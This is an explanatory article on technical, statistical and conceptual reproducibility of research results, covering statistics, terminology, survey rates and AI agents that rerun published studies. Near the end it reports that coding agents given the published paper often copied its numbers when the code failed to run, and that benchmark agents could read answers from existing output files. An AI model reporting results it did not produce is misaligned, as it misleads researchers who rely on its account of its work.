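# Technical, statistical and conceptual replicability: three senses of reproducing a research result

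## What does it mean to reproduce a result, and why are three senses distinguished?

A research result is reproducible if it comes out again when someone repeats the work behind it. Scientists have long required this before accepting a finding as knowledge. Reproducibility itself became a subject of research in the 2010s, after large projects tried to repeat published studies in psychology, medicine and other fields, with disappointing results. In a 2016 *Nature* poll, 52% of the scientists surveyed believed that science faced a "replication crisis", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results*.

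Repeating a study can mean different things. A second researcher may run the original program again on the original data. The researcher may instead change something that ought to make no difference, such as the random numbers the program uses or the particular patients in the sample. Or the researcher may test whether the finding holds at another hospital, with different machines and patients. In 2019 the computer scientist Matthew McDermott and colleagues called these technical, statistical and conceptual replicability, respectively. They were writing about machine learning for health, in which programs learn from patient data to predict or diagnose. Psychology, economics and statistics have related distinctions, often under other names.

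### What a computational result consists of

In an invented example, a team trains two models, A and B, to detect a disease from patient data. It trains each model once, with one random seed, on records from one hospital, then tests both on the same 1,000 other patients from that hospital. Model A gives the right diagnosis for 820 patients and model B for 840, so the team concludes that B is the better model.

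| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 780 | 40 | 820 |
| A wrong | 60 | 120 | 180 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The two models are both right or both wrong on 900 patients. The whole difference between them comes from the other 100, where B alone is right on 60 and A alone is right on 40.

The claim is the statement that the study is supposed to support, here that B is the better model. The numbers 820 and 840 are the evidence for it. A second run might give 816 and 838, and the claim would still stand. *Reproducibility in machine learning for medical imaging* (Colliot, Thibeau-Sutre and Burgos, 2022) counts a study's limitations as part of its claims, since they define where the claims apply.

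The numbers in a paper depend on the data and the code. The data are the patient records. Colliot and colleagues want authors to specify which participants and scans they used, even when the database is public. The code includes the program that trains and tests the models, as well as the preprocessing steps that select patients, handle missing values and put measurements on a common scale. According to Wu, Wu and Sun (2026), in *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, inconsistent and poorly documented preprocessing leads researchers to report different performance for the same task on the same dataset.

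The data split divides the records into a part for training and a part for testing, so that nobody judges a model on cases used to train it. The random seed is the number that determines a program's pseudo-random choices, such as the initial values of a model's parameters or the order of the training cases. The software environment includes the operating system, the versions of the software libraries and, by extension, the hardware, down to the model of the graphics processor. The US National Academies, in *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), recommend that researchers supply the data, methods and computational environment with a computational result. They also ask for the intermediate results of any random step that cannot be repeated even in principle.

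### Standard error, confidence interval, p-value, effect size

The 1,000 test patients are a sample, and another 1,000 from the same hospital would give slightly different scores. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation. For a proportion p measured on n cases it is √(p(1−p)/n), which gives about 1.2 percentage points for each model. The difference between the models has a smaller standard error, about 1.0 point, because both models saw the same patients and only the 100 disagreements add noise. If the team had tested A and B on separate sets of 1,000 patients, it would be about 1.7 points. The standard error measures precision, not accuracy. The National Academies illustrate the distinction with an archery target, where three arrows can land close together but far from the bull's eye. Similarly, if a hospital always mislabels the same kind of patient, the scores will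 be precise but wrong. Colliot and colleagues warn that machine-learning researchers must not compute a standard error from repeated runs of cross-validation (rotating which part of the data serves as the test set), because they can shrink it to almost nothing by adding runs.

A confidence interval uses the standard error to give a range around an estimate. If the sampling were repeated many times, the method used to construct a 95% interval would capture the true value 95% of the time. The interval is commonly calculated as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For B's lead of 2 points, this gives a range from 0.04 to 3.96 points, so the data fit a lead near zero about as well as a lead of almost 4 points.

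The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if no real difference existed. In that case each of the 100 disagreements would be like a fair coin toss, and the p-value is the probability that 100 tosses split 60 to 40 or more unevenly. The exact value is 0.057, while the usual normal approximation gives 0.046. Many fields call a result "statistically significant" when p falls below 0.05, so the team could report B's lead as significant or not, depending on which of these two accepted calculations it uses. Because both calculations assume there is no real difference, the p-value is not the probability that the claim is false.

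Effect size is the magnitude of the difference. Here it is B's 2-point lead over A in accuracy, which amounts to 20 more correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients (160 errors instead of 180). Psychologists often standardize it, for example by dividing a difference in averages by the standard deviation (the typical spread between individuals), so that they can compare studies that used different scales. Effect size doesn't depend on the sample size, but the p-value does. With 10,000 patients and the same proportions, B's lead would still be 2 points, while the p-value would drop below one in a billion.

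### Technically, statistically and conceptually identical conditions

McDermott, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reproducibility in machine learning for health research*, distinguish three senses of reproducing a result by asking whether it recurs under technically, statistically or conceptually identical conditions.

Technical replicability means that the same code, run on the same data, yields the reported numbers. In the example, someone reruns the team's program with the same records, split and seed, and checks whether the results are again 820 and 840. McDermott and colleagues observe that most people in machine learning understand reproducibility this way, and they consider it a small part of the goal.

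Statistical replicability allows variation in anything that should not matter statistically. The second researcher retrains both models from a new seed, splits the records differently into training and test sets, or draws another 1,000 patients from the same population (the whole set of cases that the sample represents). The scores will change, so model A might now get 825 right and B 838. The finding should still hold, in the sense that the old and new results are statistically equivalent.

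For conceptual replicability, the new conditions need only fit the high-level description of the effect. They might involve a different hospital, a different make of scanner, or a new program written from the published description. Physicists have long tested results this way. Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, gives the example of the speed of light, for which scientists expect independent confirmation by different experimental methods as well as a repeat of the first measurement.

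The requirement that conditions be identical becomes less strict from technical to statistical to conceptual replicability. Technical replicability requires every bit of the input to be the same. Statistical replicability requires only that the data and the model come from the same random process, so the particular outcomes may differ. Conceptual replicability requires only that the conditions fit the same verbal description, so two researchers who interpret that description differently can disagree over whether the conditions were identical.

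McDermott and colleagues distinguish the three senses because a failure in each means something different. If the technical test fails, the authors cannot demonstrate their result. If the statistical test fails, the result does not hold up under further sampling and ordinary variation. If the conceptual test fails, the result depended on some unobserved feature of how the data were produced, which may be absent where doctors eventually use the model. For example, one model might outperform another only because of how one hospital's scanner renders images. Reruns and new seeds would then keep confirming an advantage that disappears at another hospital.

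They also relate statistical replicability to internal validity and conceptual replicability to external validity, two older ideas from social science. External validity is whether a finding extends beyond the cases studied, so it is close to conceptual replicability. The link between statistical replicability and internal validity is looser, at least under the scheme of Gómez, Juristo and Vegas that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. In that scheme, a repeat that guards against sampling error establishes "conclusion validity", while internal validity is whether the experimental manipulation caused the result, rather than a faulty instrument or a quirk of the laboratory.

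Conceptual replicability also depends on how much a paper claims. McDermott and colleagues note that broader claims are harder to replicate. From the same 1,000 patients, a team could claim that B beats A on adult patients at one hospital, or that B beats A on all patients everywhere. For the second claim to hold, B must also win in children's wards, in rural clinics and on equipment that the team has never seen.

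Between 2019 and 2021 the group changed its labels. The first version used "replicability" for all three senses. The second uses "reproducibility" for all three and keeps "replicability" only as an alternative name for the conceptual sense. The underlying tests are the same, but someone who has read only one version can easily mistake the new term for a new idea.

Researchers disagree about which of the three deserves priority. Colliot and colleagues rank them by how much support they lend a finding, with conceptual replication first, statistical second and an exact rerun last. A rerun needs all the original materials, while a conceptual replication in theory needs only a sufficiently detailed paper. Wu and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They treat the technical test as a prerequisite for investigating the other two, and doubt that general validity is always necessary, since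 a model that works only for certain patients can still be valuable to those patients. The technical test is not strictly a prerequisite, because another hospital could compare its own versions of A and B without seeing the team's code. Their argument is more persuasive when a replication fails. If B loses at the second hospital and nobody has the original code, nobody can tell whether the finding failed to generalize or the second hospital built B wrongly, as Colliot and colleagues accept.

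### How many papers allow the tests

To compare health research with the rest of machine learning, McDermott and colleagues annotated by hand 511 papers from machine learning conferences held between 2017 and 2019. The papers covered health, computer vision (the analysis of images), natural language processing (the analysis of text) and general machine learning. The annotators noted whether the code and data were public, what kinds of dataset the authors used, and whether they reported the variance of their results, for example as an average and a standard deviation over several random splits. Public data and code relate to technical replicability, reported variance to statistical replicability, and the use of more than one dataset to conceptual replicability. The 2019 version used a little over 100 health papers. The extended version used more than 200, according to the description of the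 group's published annotations, *Reproducibility in Machine Learning and Healthcare Paper Annotation Datasets* (2021).

| Share of papers that… | Health | Computer vision | Language processing | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| use public data | about 55% | over 90% | over 90% | about 85% |
| release code | about 21% | about 39% | about 48% | above health |
| report variance | about 44% | about 21% | about 32% | about 37% |
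| use several datasets | about 23% | about 80% | about 58% | above health |

For general machine learning McDermott and colleagues plot the shares for code and for several datasets without stating them in figures.

Health papers trail on everything except variance. Privacy explains part of the gap, since hospitals cannot simply post patient records online. Because few datasets are public, many groups work on the same ones, and their methods may fit the peculiarities of those datasets. The gap is widest in the last row, and McDermott and colleagues attribute it to the lack of datasets that span several institutions and the limited use of those that exist.

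These percentages measure how often papers supplied the means for a check or did part of it themselves, not how often a check succeeded. The annotators did not rerun the 511 studies. McDermott and colleagues point out that released code may not run, may omit critical details or may fail to generate the published numbers. The percentages also depend on which papers are sampled. An earlier survey found that only 6% of artificial intelligence papers released code, lower than any figure in the table. McDermott and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because that survey covered other conferences and an earlier period, 2013 to 2016.

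Wu and colleagues made a larger and more recent count, though they checked each paper less carefully. They collected 528 papers from three conferences on health and machine learning and 2,082 from PubMed, the US database of biomedical literature, all from 2018 to 2024, and used software to search the text for the names of well-known datasets and for links to code. They found that 74% of the papers relied on private data or did not share code. About 60 to 70% of the conference papers used public data, compared with 25% of the PubMed papers. When they checked 30 papers by hand, half used public data, whereas the software had found it in only a third, so the 74% may be somewhat too high. But some of the links may lead to code that does not work, which would make the figure too low. The 2021 survey covered such a different mix of papers that comparing the two counts cannot show whether practice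 has improved.

### The same words with other meanings

Outside machine learning for health, the same ideas go by conflicting names. In the early 1990s the geophysicist Jon Claerbout called for "reproducible research", meaning that researchers should publish their data and code so that others could regenerate the results. According to *Replicability or reproducibility?*, a paper on computational neuroscience, Claerbout used "replication" for writing new code from a published description, and many authors switched the two words after an influential paper by Chris Drummond. The National Academies adopted a version of the older usage in 2019. Their report also includes the engineer Lorena Barba's classification of disciplines into those that treat the words as synonyms, those that use "reproducibility" for reusing the original data and code, and those that use it for getting the same result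 independently.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, has used "replicated" and "reproduced" in opposite ways at different times. It awards badges to papers whose results another team has confirmed. Under the first rules, which ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) preserves, "Results Replicated" meant that the other team had used at least some of the authors' own artifacts, such as code and data, and "Results Reproduced" meant that it had used none. ACM swapped the two meanings in 2020 after discussions with the US National Information Standards Organization, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) records. Badges issued after 15 May 2020 follow the new meanings and carry a version number, which readers need to tell which meaning applies. The swap also left the archived page for the old rules inconsistent. Its heading for "reproducibility"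 specifies a different experimental setup, but the definition underneath describes another group using the author's own artifacts.

Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis (2016), in *What does research reproducibility mean?*, tried to avoid the dispute over terms by distinguishing methods reproducibility, results reproducibility and inferential reproducibility. The Publication Plan (2016), in *what is reproducibility*, summarises methods reproducibility as the ability to repeat an experiment with the same materials and methods and get the same results. Results reproducibility is agreement between the original study and a new one that follows its procedures closely. In psychology the usual distinction is between direct replication, which repeats a study's procedure on new participants, and conceptual replication, which deliberately changes the procedure to test the underlying idea.

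The newest definitions come from *A Brief Glossary of Terms about Repeatability* (2025), by the psychologist Brian Nosek and colleagues. It uses "reproducibility" for repeating the same analysis on the same data and "replicability" for testing the same question with independent data. The glossary follows confusion over these terms, including at the Center for Open Science. In *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025), the Center acknowledges that it led "Reproducibility Projects" that collected new data, which most researchers would call replication.

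| Vocabulary | Technical | Statistical | Conceptual |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDermott and colleagues, 2021 | technical reproducibility | statistical reproducibility | conceptual reproducibility, or replicability |
| Colliot and colleagues | exact reproducibility | statistical reproducibility | conceptual reproducibility |
| National Academies | reproducibility | replicability (new data only) | replicability; generalizability for other contexts or populations |
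| ACM, before the swap | Results Replicated | no separate badge | Results Reproduced |
| ACM, after the swap | Results Reproduced | no separate badge | Results Replicated |
| Goodman and colleagues | methods reproducibility | results reproducibility | no close match |
| Psychology | computational reproducibility | direct replication | conceptual replication |
| *A Brief Glossary of Terms about Repeatability* | reproducibility | replicability (new data only) | replicability |

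The matches are rough, and some rows divide the subject by a different criterion. The ACM classifies studies by who made the artifacts, which include data. A team that writes its own code but tests it on patient records supplied by the original team therefore earns the same badge as one that only reruns the original program. The ACM's first rules also did not require identical numbers, only agreement within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment and no change to the main claims. This makes the first column more lenient for the ACM than for anyone else in the table.

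Goodman and colleagues' third term, inferential reproducibility, has no place in this scheme. It concerns the conclusions people draw, and scientists may agree on the findings but conclude different things from them (Scientifically Sound, 2017, in a post also titled *What does research reproducibility mean?*). Two doctors could accept all the numbers for A and B but disagree over whether a lead of 2 points makes B "better". The 2025 glossary also has an extra term, robustness, for a different but defensible analysis of the same data. Colliot and colleagues add measurement reproducibility, the variation in a measurement when the same patient has two scans. They treat it separately because it concerns individual patients, whereas the other three concern a finding about a group.

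Psychology's distinction between direct and conceptual replication fits the three senses least well on the term they share, "conceptual". The psychologist Stefan Schmidt, whose typology the Stanford Encyclopedia describes as influential, reserves "conceptual replication" for attempts to verify the hypothesis behind a study, and counts an attempt to generalize to a new population as a variant of direct replication. A test of A and B at a second hospital, with everything else unchanged, would therefore be direct under Schmidt's definition but usually conceptual under McDermott's.

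The three senses are not a complete list. Gómez, Juristo and Vegas counted 79 types of replication in a survey of scholarly classifications from many disciplines. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, reviewed 101 papers on artificial intelligence and machine learning that described themselves as being about repeatability, reproducibility or replicability, and sorted them into eight topics. The largest topic, with about 20% of the papers, was how to decide which of two models is better, which is not a kind of repetition. Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Machine Learning*, recommend Claerbout's usage and choose not to introduce new terms. They also keep the computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen's useful distinction between experiments, which can be reproduced, and hypotheses or theories, which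 can only gain or lose support.

### Where a fresh sample belongs

The line between statistical and conceptual replicability is the hardest to draw. Suppose a new team tests A and B on 1,000 new patients. Whether this tests statistical or conceptual replicability depends more on the population the original claim covers than on what the team does.

If the new patients come from the same hospital a month later, nearly everyone would call this a test of statistical replicability. But McDermott and colleagues cite evidence that models for health records can lose accuracy over the years as medical practice changes, so patients from the same hospital ten years later may be a different population.

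Now suppose the patients come from a second hospital at the other end of the country. If the original claim was that B is better for patients of the first hospital, the new patients are outside its population. The test is then conceptual, and a win for A would mark a limit of the claim without refuting it. If the claim was that B is better for patients in the country's hospitals generally, the new patients are a further sample from its population, and a win for A is evidence against it. The patients, code and scores are the same in both cases, and only the claim differs. The original study also gives weaker support to the wider claim, because its 1,000 patients were not a random sample of the country's patients. Its standard error of 1.0 point measures how much results vary between samples of patients at one hospital, not how much they vary between hospitals.

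Colliot and colleagues would sort these cases by how closely the new sample resembles the original. They would still call a replication statistical if the new sample had similar ages, disease stages and scanners, and conceptual if it had different demographics and came from different hospitals. They call the boundary fuzzy and do not think such questions matter much. They are probably right about the label, but what a failure implies matters more, because if a claim does not specify a population, its defenders can choose one afterwards. For example, if the first team claims that "B is the better model" and A wins at the second hospital, the team can reply that it meant only its own patients. Psychologists have long had a version of this argument over direct and conceptual replications.

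The remedy is to fix the scope of a claim in advance. Colliot and colleagues give the example of a study reporting that an algorithm outlines brain tumours with a stated accuracy on images with minimal artifacts from scanners of 3 tesla (a measure of magnetic field strength), and that its performance at 1.5 tesla is unknown. A later test at 3 tesla checks the claim, while a test at 1.5 tesla explores beyond it. The statisticians Ron Kenett and Galit Shmueli would base the whole terminology on scope. They propose dropping the lists of which conditions stay constant and which change, and asking instead what each study's findings are meant to generalize to.

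## What does rerunning the same code on the same data show, and how often does it work?

Rerunning the original code on the original data should be the easiest of the three tests to pass, because the second researcher changes nothing. But for most published papers, nobody outside the original team can attempt it, because the team has not shared the materials. A substantial minority of the attempts that are made fail.

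### The steps of a rerun

The researcher first needs the data and the code, which may be in a public repository, on a personal website or available from the authors on request. "The data" can mean the raw records or the cleaned table that the authors analysed, and this determines how much of the work the rerun checks. With only the cleaned table behind the comparison of models A and B, the rerun checks the training and scoring of the models, but not the earlier decisions about which patients to leave out. The version of the data also matters. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat well-known artificial intelligence studies. In five cases the dataset they found online did not match the one in the article, and they reproduced none of the five.

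The researcher then rebuilds the software environment, because a program written for one version of a library may crash or calculate differently under another. Many obstacles at this stage are trivial. The 20% Statistician's *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (2026) lists several that are common in public repositories. The code may refer to a file that is missing or has been renamed, fail to load all the libraries it uses, or contain a file path that exists only on the author's own computer. Metacheck, the software that the post introduces, searches for such mistakes automatically without needing AI.

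Often the program still needs repairs before it will run. Correcting a file path does not change the analysis, but rewriting a part that will not run replaces the original code with the researcher's guess at it, so any difference in the results may come from that guess.

The last step is to compare the output with the paper. Running the program without an error message is not enough, because the output may lack half the numbers in the paper's tables. Someone has to find the matching line of output for each reported number. Sometimes no line matches because the authors calculated the number elsewhere, for example by hand. This comparison takes a lot of time, so many checks cover only a paper's main result.

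### Identical numbers, close numbers, same conclusion

If a rerun of the invented study matches the published counts of 820 correct diagnoses for A and 840 for B, we can safely conclude that this code and these data produce the published results, since two different analyses would rarely agree to the last digit by accident.

Many checks also accept numbers within a stated tolerance. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) calls a claim precisely reproduced if every statistic compared, such as the sample size, the effect and the p-value, matches the paper. It calls a claim approximately reproduced if at least one statistic differs but all are within 15% of the original, or within 0.05 for p-values. An approximate match shows that the analysis yields roughly the published numbers, but not that the shared code is the code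 the authors ran, because a slightly different version could also give results within the tolerance.

How strict a tolerance is depends on the number it applies to. B's lead is 20 patients, so a 15% tolerance allows a lead of between 17 and 23. Applied to B's score of 840, the same tolerance would allow scores from 714 to 966, including some at which A beats B. The rule for p-values is also loose near the usual threshold of 0.05. A p-value of 0.046 in the paper and 0.09 in the rerun would count as approximately the same, although only the first is below the threshold.

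The most lenient standard requires only the same conclusion. Suppose the rerun gives 819 for A and 833 for B. The lead is now 14, which is 30% smaller and outside the tolerance, but B is still ahead. The rerun supports the claim that B is better on these data, but not the published size of the lead, which a hospital would want to know before paying for B. Agreement on a conclusion can also be easy to reach. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, compared recalculated coefficients from social science papers with the published ones, and found that guessing "positive" every time would have matched the published sign in 68% of cases.

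### What a successful rerun establishes

A successful rerun shows that the reported numbers come from this code and this data, which rules out typing errors, tables left over from an earlier draft, and numbers that no program produced. It rules out little else unless someone also reads the code.

Suppose the team's scoring program counts a patient as correctly diagnosed whenever a model returns no answer, and that B returns no answer for 30 patients while A always returns one. B's true score is then 810, lower than A's, but every rerun will still give 840 because it repeats the mistake. Reruns also repeat the effects of a bad design or of data leakage, in which the training data contain information that would not be available when doctors use the model.

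The best-known error of this kind comes from economics. *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, examined 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009. It reported average growth of −0.1% a year when public debt exceeded 90% of national income, against roughly 3 to 4% at lower levels of debt. Politicians cited the result to support spending cuts. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, could not reproduce the averages from public data, so he asked Reinhart and Rogoff for their working spreadsheet, and they sent it.

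Using the spreadsheet, Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin came close to the published figures and saw how they had been calculated. Their critique, *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* (2014), identifies three main problems. The averaging formula stopped five rows too early, leaving out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. The calculation also omitted some early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Finally, it gave every country the same weight, however many years of high debt the country had. New Zealand's one included year, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%, therefore counted as much as the United Kingdom's 19 years of growth at about 2.4%. With the formula corrected, the missing years restored and every year weighted equally, average growth above the 90% line was 2.2%.

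The famous formula error lowered the average by only about 0.3 points on its own. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted it but defended the equal weights, arguing that a few countries with long spells of debt should not dominate the average. Economists can reasonably disagree about the weights, but not about the missing rows. A rerun would have exposed neither problem, because the spreadsheet gave the same averages each time. The three critics found the problems because they could read the formulas.

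A failed rerun doesn't settle whether the finding is true either. Miske and colleagues point out that a rerun can fail because the data or software differ from the original, because the paper describes the analysis incompletely, or because the person doing the rerun makes a mistake. For example, Herndon's first attempt with the public data gave different averages, but nobody could tell whose numbers were wrong, or why, until the spreadsheet arrived.

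### How often social science papers pass

Miske and colleagues carried out the most comprehensive check in the social and behavioural sciences, with 128 researchers. They drew a stratified random sample of 600 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, in fields from economics to psychology and education. They looked for each paper's data and code online and, if they found none, wrote to the authors. Authors made data available for 144 papers (24%). Only 20% of the 600 papers had both data and code available, according to Western University's press release on the study, *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* For 38 other papers, the researchers could rebuild the dataset from its sources, such as a census. They assessed 143 of these 182 papers.

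Some papers contained several claims, 551 in all, so the researchers weighted the claims to make each paper count once, which is why the results include fractions of a paper. They reproduced 76.6 papers (53.6%) precisely and 105.0 (73.5%) at least approximately. The rates depended heavily on what the authors had shared.

| What the analysts had | At least approximate | Precise |
|---|---|---|
| Original data and code | 91% | 77% |
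| Original data only | about 73% | about 43% |
| Data rebuilt from its sources | 38% | 11% |
| All 143 papers | 73.5% | 53.6% |

The data-only rates come from the accepted manuscript of the *Nature* paper by Miske and colleagues. Other figures in that manuscript differ from the published ones by up to three percentage points. The data-only rates are based on about 22 papers, so the true rate of precise reproduction could be anywhere from 26% to 63%. The other rows use the published figures.

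The 73.5% figure is the better estimate of how often authors report their numbers accurately, though authors who share data may be more careful than those who do not. It is far too high as a measure of how much of the literature an outsider can verify, because 105 papers are only 17.5% of the 600. The scoring was also generous, because Miske and colleagues kept the attempt that came closest to the original in the 49 papers where more than one team had tried the same claim.

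Sharing code probably helps, because the analyst no longer has to guess at undocumented steps. But the comparison in the table is not an experiment, and papers with code differ in other ways. Political science and economics did better than the other fields, and their journals were more likely to require sharing. In an exploratory analysis, 40% of papers from journals with no requirements reproduced precisely, compared with 65 to 72% of papers from journals that required data, code or a check before publication. Miske and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. The share of the 62 journals that require data sharing rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% in 2025, so newer papers may reproduce more often.

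*Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* (Brodeur et al., 2026) examined 110 articles from leading journals with data and code sharing policies and found more than 85% of the claims computationally reproducible. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* describes two earlier attempts with much lower rates. Chang and Li reproduced 33% of the results of 67 economics papers without the authors' help and 43% with it. Stodden and colleagues reproduced 26% of the findings in 204 papers from *Science*, which already had a sharing policy. These figures are not strictly comparable, because some studies count papers without usable materials as failures and others exclude them.

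Rates also differ between studies because reruns start at different points. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, report on 64 articles that *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. When teams started from the original authors' final dataset, 58% of the articles were fully reproducible and 9% were not reproducible at all. When they started from the raw data, only 28% were fully reproducible and 37% were not reproducible at all. The analysis code usually ran, but teams had difficulty with the earlier steps of cleaning the data, excluding observations and constructing variables.

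### How often AI research passes

The success rate usually cited for artificial intelligence comes from a replication study by Gundersen and colleagues. They took 30 empirical articles, the ten most cited from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight that required new data or special hardware, and spent at most 40 hours of focused work on each of the others. They did not contact the original authors because they held that the published documentation should suffice.

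Each experiment was graded as identical (the same output), consistent (different output but the same conclusion) or failed. A paper counted as reproduced if at least some of its experiments were identical or consistent.

| What the authors shared | Papers | Fully reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed or no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

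The often-quoted success rates are 86% (6 of 7 papers) with code and data, and 33% (5 of 15) with data only. The difference is large, but with so few papers, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 49% to 97% for the higher rate and from about 15% to 58% for the lower. An exact test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.06.

The standard for "reproduced" was also loose. Gundersen and colleagues ran out of time on 12 of the 22 papers and completed every experiment in only three. One of the six successes with shared code was based on one experiment out of ten. Only two of the seven papers with shared code gave an identical result for any experiment, so most of the agreement was on conclusions. That makes the 86% success rate hard to compare with the 77% of social science papers whose numbers matched exactly when data and code were available.

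Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) apply these two rates to AI research in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*. They used a language model to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 and record what each documented. The share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. From this they estimate that the reproducibility of AI research rose from 28% to 64%.

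Coakley and colleagues did not rerun any of the papers. Their estimate is a weighted average based on two success rates, 86% for papers with open code and data and 33% for papers with open data only. Papers that use private data add nothing to the total. In 2024, 64% of papers had open code and data and another 27% had open data only, which gives an estimate of 64% (0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33%). In 2014 the shares were 11% and 57%, which gives 28%. The whole rise comes from increased sharing, because they assumed the same success rates in both years. If the true rates were at the lower ends of their confidence intervals, the 2024 estimate would be about 35%, and at the upper ends about 78%. Coakley and colleagues describe the estimate as highly uncertain.

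A second weakness is that the language model recorded only whether a paper mentions a link to code, not what the link leads to. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, had an AI system inspect the code of 100 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS, one of the five conferences. Of these papers, 87% released code, but only 8% had code that the system could locate for every result it traced. Machine learning researchers checked 120 of the problems it reported and judged 10% of them incorrect or trivial, so most of the gaps are probably real. The increase in code sharing is well documented, but it is not known how many of the newer papers would pass a rerun.

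### Reruns by AI agents

All these studies were small or partial because reruns took so much skilled labour. Since 2025, AI agents, in which a language model writes and runs code by itself, have removed much of that labour.

The standard test of whether AI agents can rerun published research has been CORE-Bench, a set of tasks built from papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At its hardest level, the agent receives a paper's code and data and must install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results. In 2024 the best agent solved 19% of these tasks. In December 2025 the benchmark's developers announced, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 95%. The same model had scored 42% in the developers' own scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and 78% in Anthropic's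 scaffold, Claude Code. The rise from 78% to 95% came from corrected grading. The original grading had rejected valid answers in eight tasks, and the developers removed a ninth because its code needed a dataset at a web address that no longer worked. According to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, the whole run cost $87, or about $2 a paper.

The benchmark is easier than real life because the code took less than 45 minutes to run, the questions covered only some of each paper's results, and the developers had already confirmed that the papers were reproducible. A follow-up, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), also found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. For example, an agent could sometimes read the answer from an output file already in the repository, without running anything. In a corrected version with 39 tasks, the best agent still scored 100%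 and several others 97%, so the shortcuts do not explain the high scores. In the logs, agents that made a targeted repair succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that abandoned the original code and started again.

Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomized experiment to measure how much time agents save. Five of them, all with master's degrees in data science, tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 machine learning and social science papers. They were randomly assigned to papers and to work with or without an agent. Over 50 sessions, reruns by hand took 2.11 times as long as reruns with the agent. The real gap is probably larger, because 5 of the 25 manual sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent needed no help after the initial setup. But the participants were taking part in their own study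 and knew when they had the agent's help. Nobody independently checked whether the reruns were correct, so the experiment is good evidence on speed but weak evidence on accuracy.

In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately AI agents reproduce published results, using 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. Claude Code solved 93.4% of the tasks and OpenAI's Codex 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex did so for 35.8%. Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of the tasks, often because of missing packages or file paths tied to the original author's computer, which also stop human researchers. About one in four of the answers it did produce was wrong. These percentages measure how well the agents perform, not how often published results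 can be reproduced, because almost all the tasks came from results that the researchers had already reproduced three times by hand.

Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because data or code were missing, and the right answer was to report this. Claude Code and Codex both did so every time. Alizadeh and colleagues then repeated the test with the published paper in the folder. Overall scores rose slightly, but Claude Code recognised only 63% of the impossible cases and Codex 90%, because the agents tended to copy the published numbers when the code could not run. A report of success from an agent with access to the published results is weak evidence that the code ran, so a careful check has to withhold those results or inspect the log.

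Kohler and colleagues withheld the code and results of 48 social science papers that human teams had already reproduced. They gave agents only the data and a description of the methods, and asked them to write the analysis from scratch. The best agent's coefficients had the published sign 91% of the time, and over 80% were within 1.96 original standard errors of the published values. This test is more demanding than a rerun, and it shows whether the paper describes the analysis well enough for someone else to repeat it. Often it didn't. One paper didn't specify which code in the data stood for Democrats, so one agent picked the wrong party. Vague papers were the largest source of mismatches, although a language model made that attribution, and human auditors confirmed only 67% of the labels they checked.

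Later in 2026, researchers moved from benchmarks to published papers. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran an automated workflow on 4,452 replication packages from five economics journals, about 40 times as many articles as Brodeur's team had examined by hand. It flagged discrepancies in the article or its appendix in 3,460 cases (78%). This is compatible with Brodeur's team reproducing 85% of claims, because one mismatched number in an appendix is enough to flag an article whose main claims all reproduce.

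Rerunning works better for main results. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (November 2026) describes audits in which agents had to reproduce a paper's headline coefficients to within 15% before going on to other analyses. In every case, the differences were no larger than the rounding in the published tables.

Conferences have begun to use agents to check papers before publication. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) covers 36 papers at STAI-X 2026. An agent ran the code and compared its output with the paper. Human reviewers decided which of the reported problems to send to the authors and judged the replies. The authors take part because they often know details that the paper leaves out.

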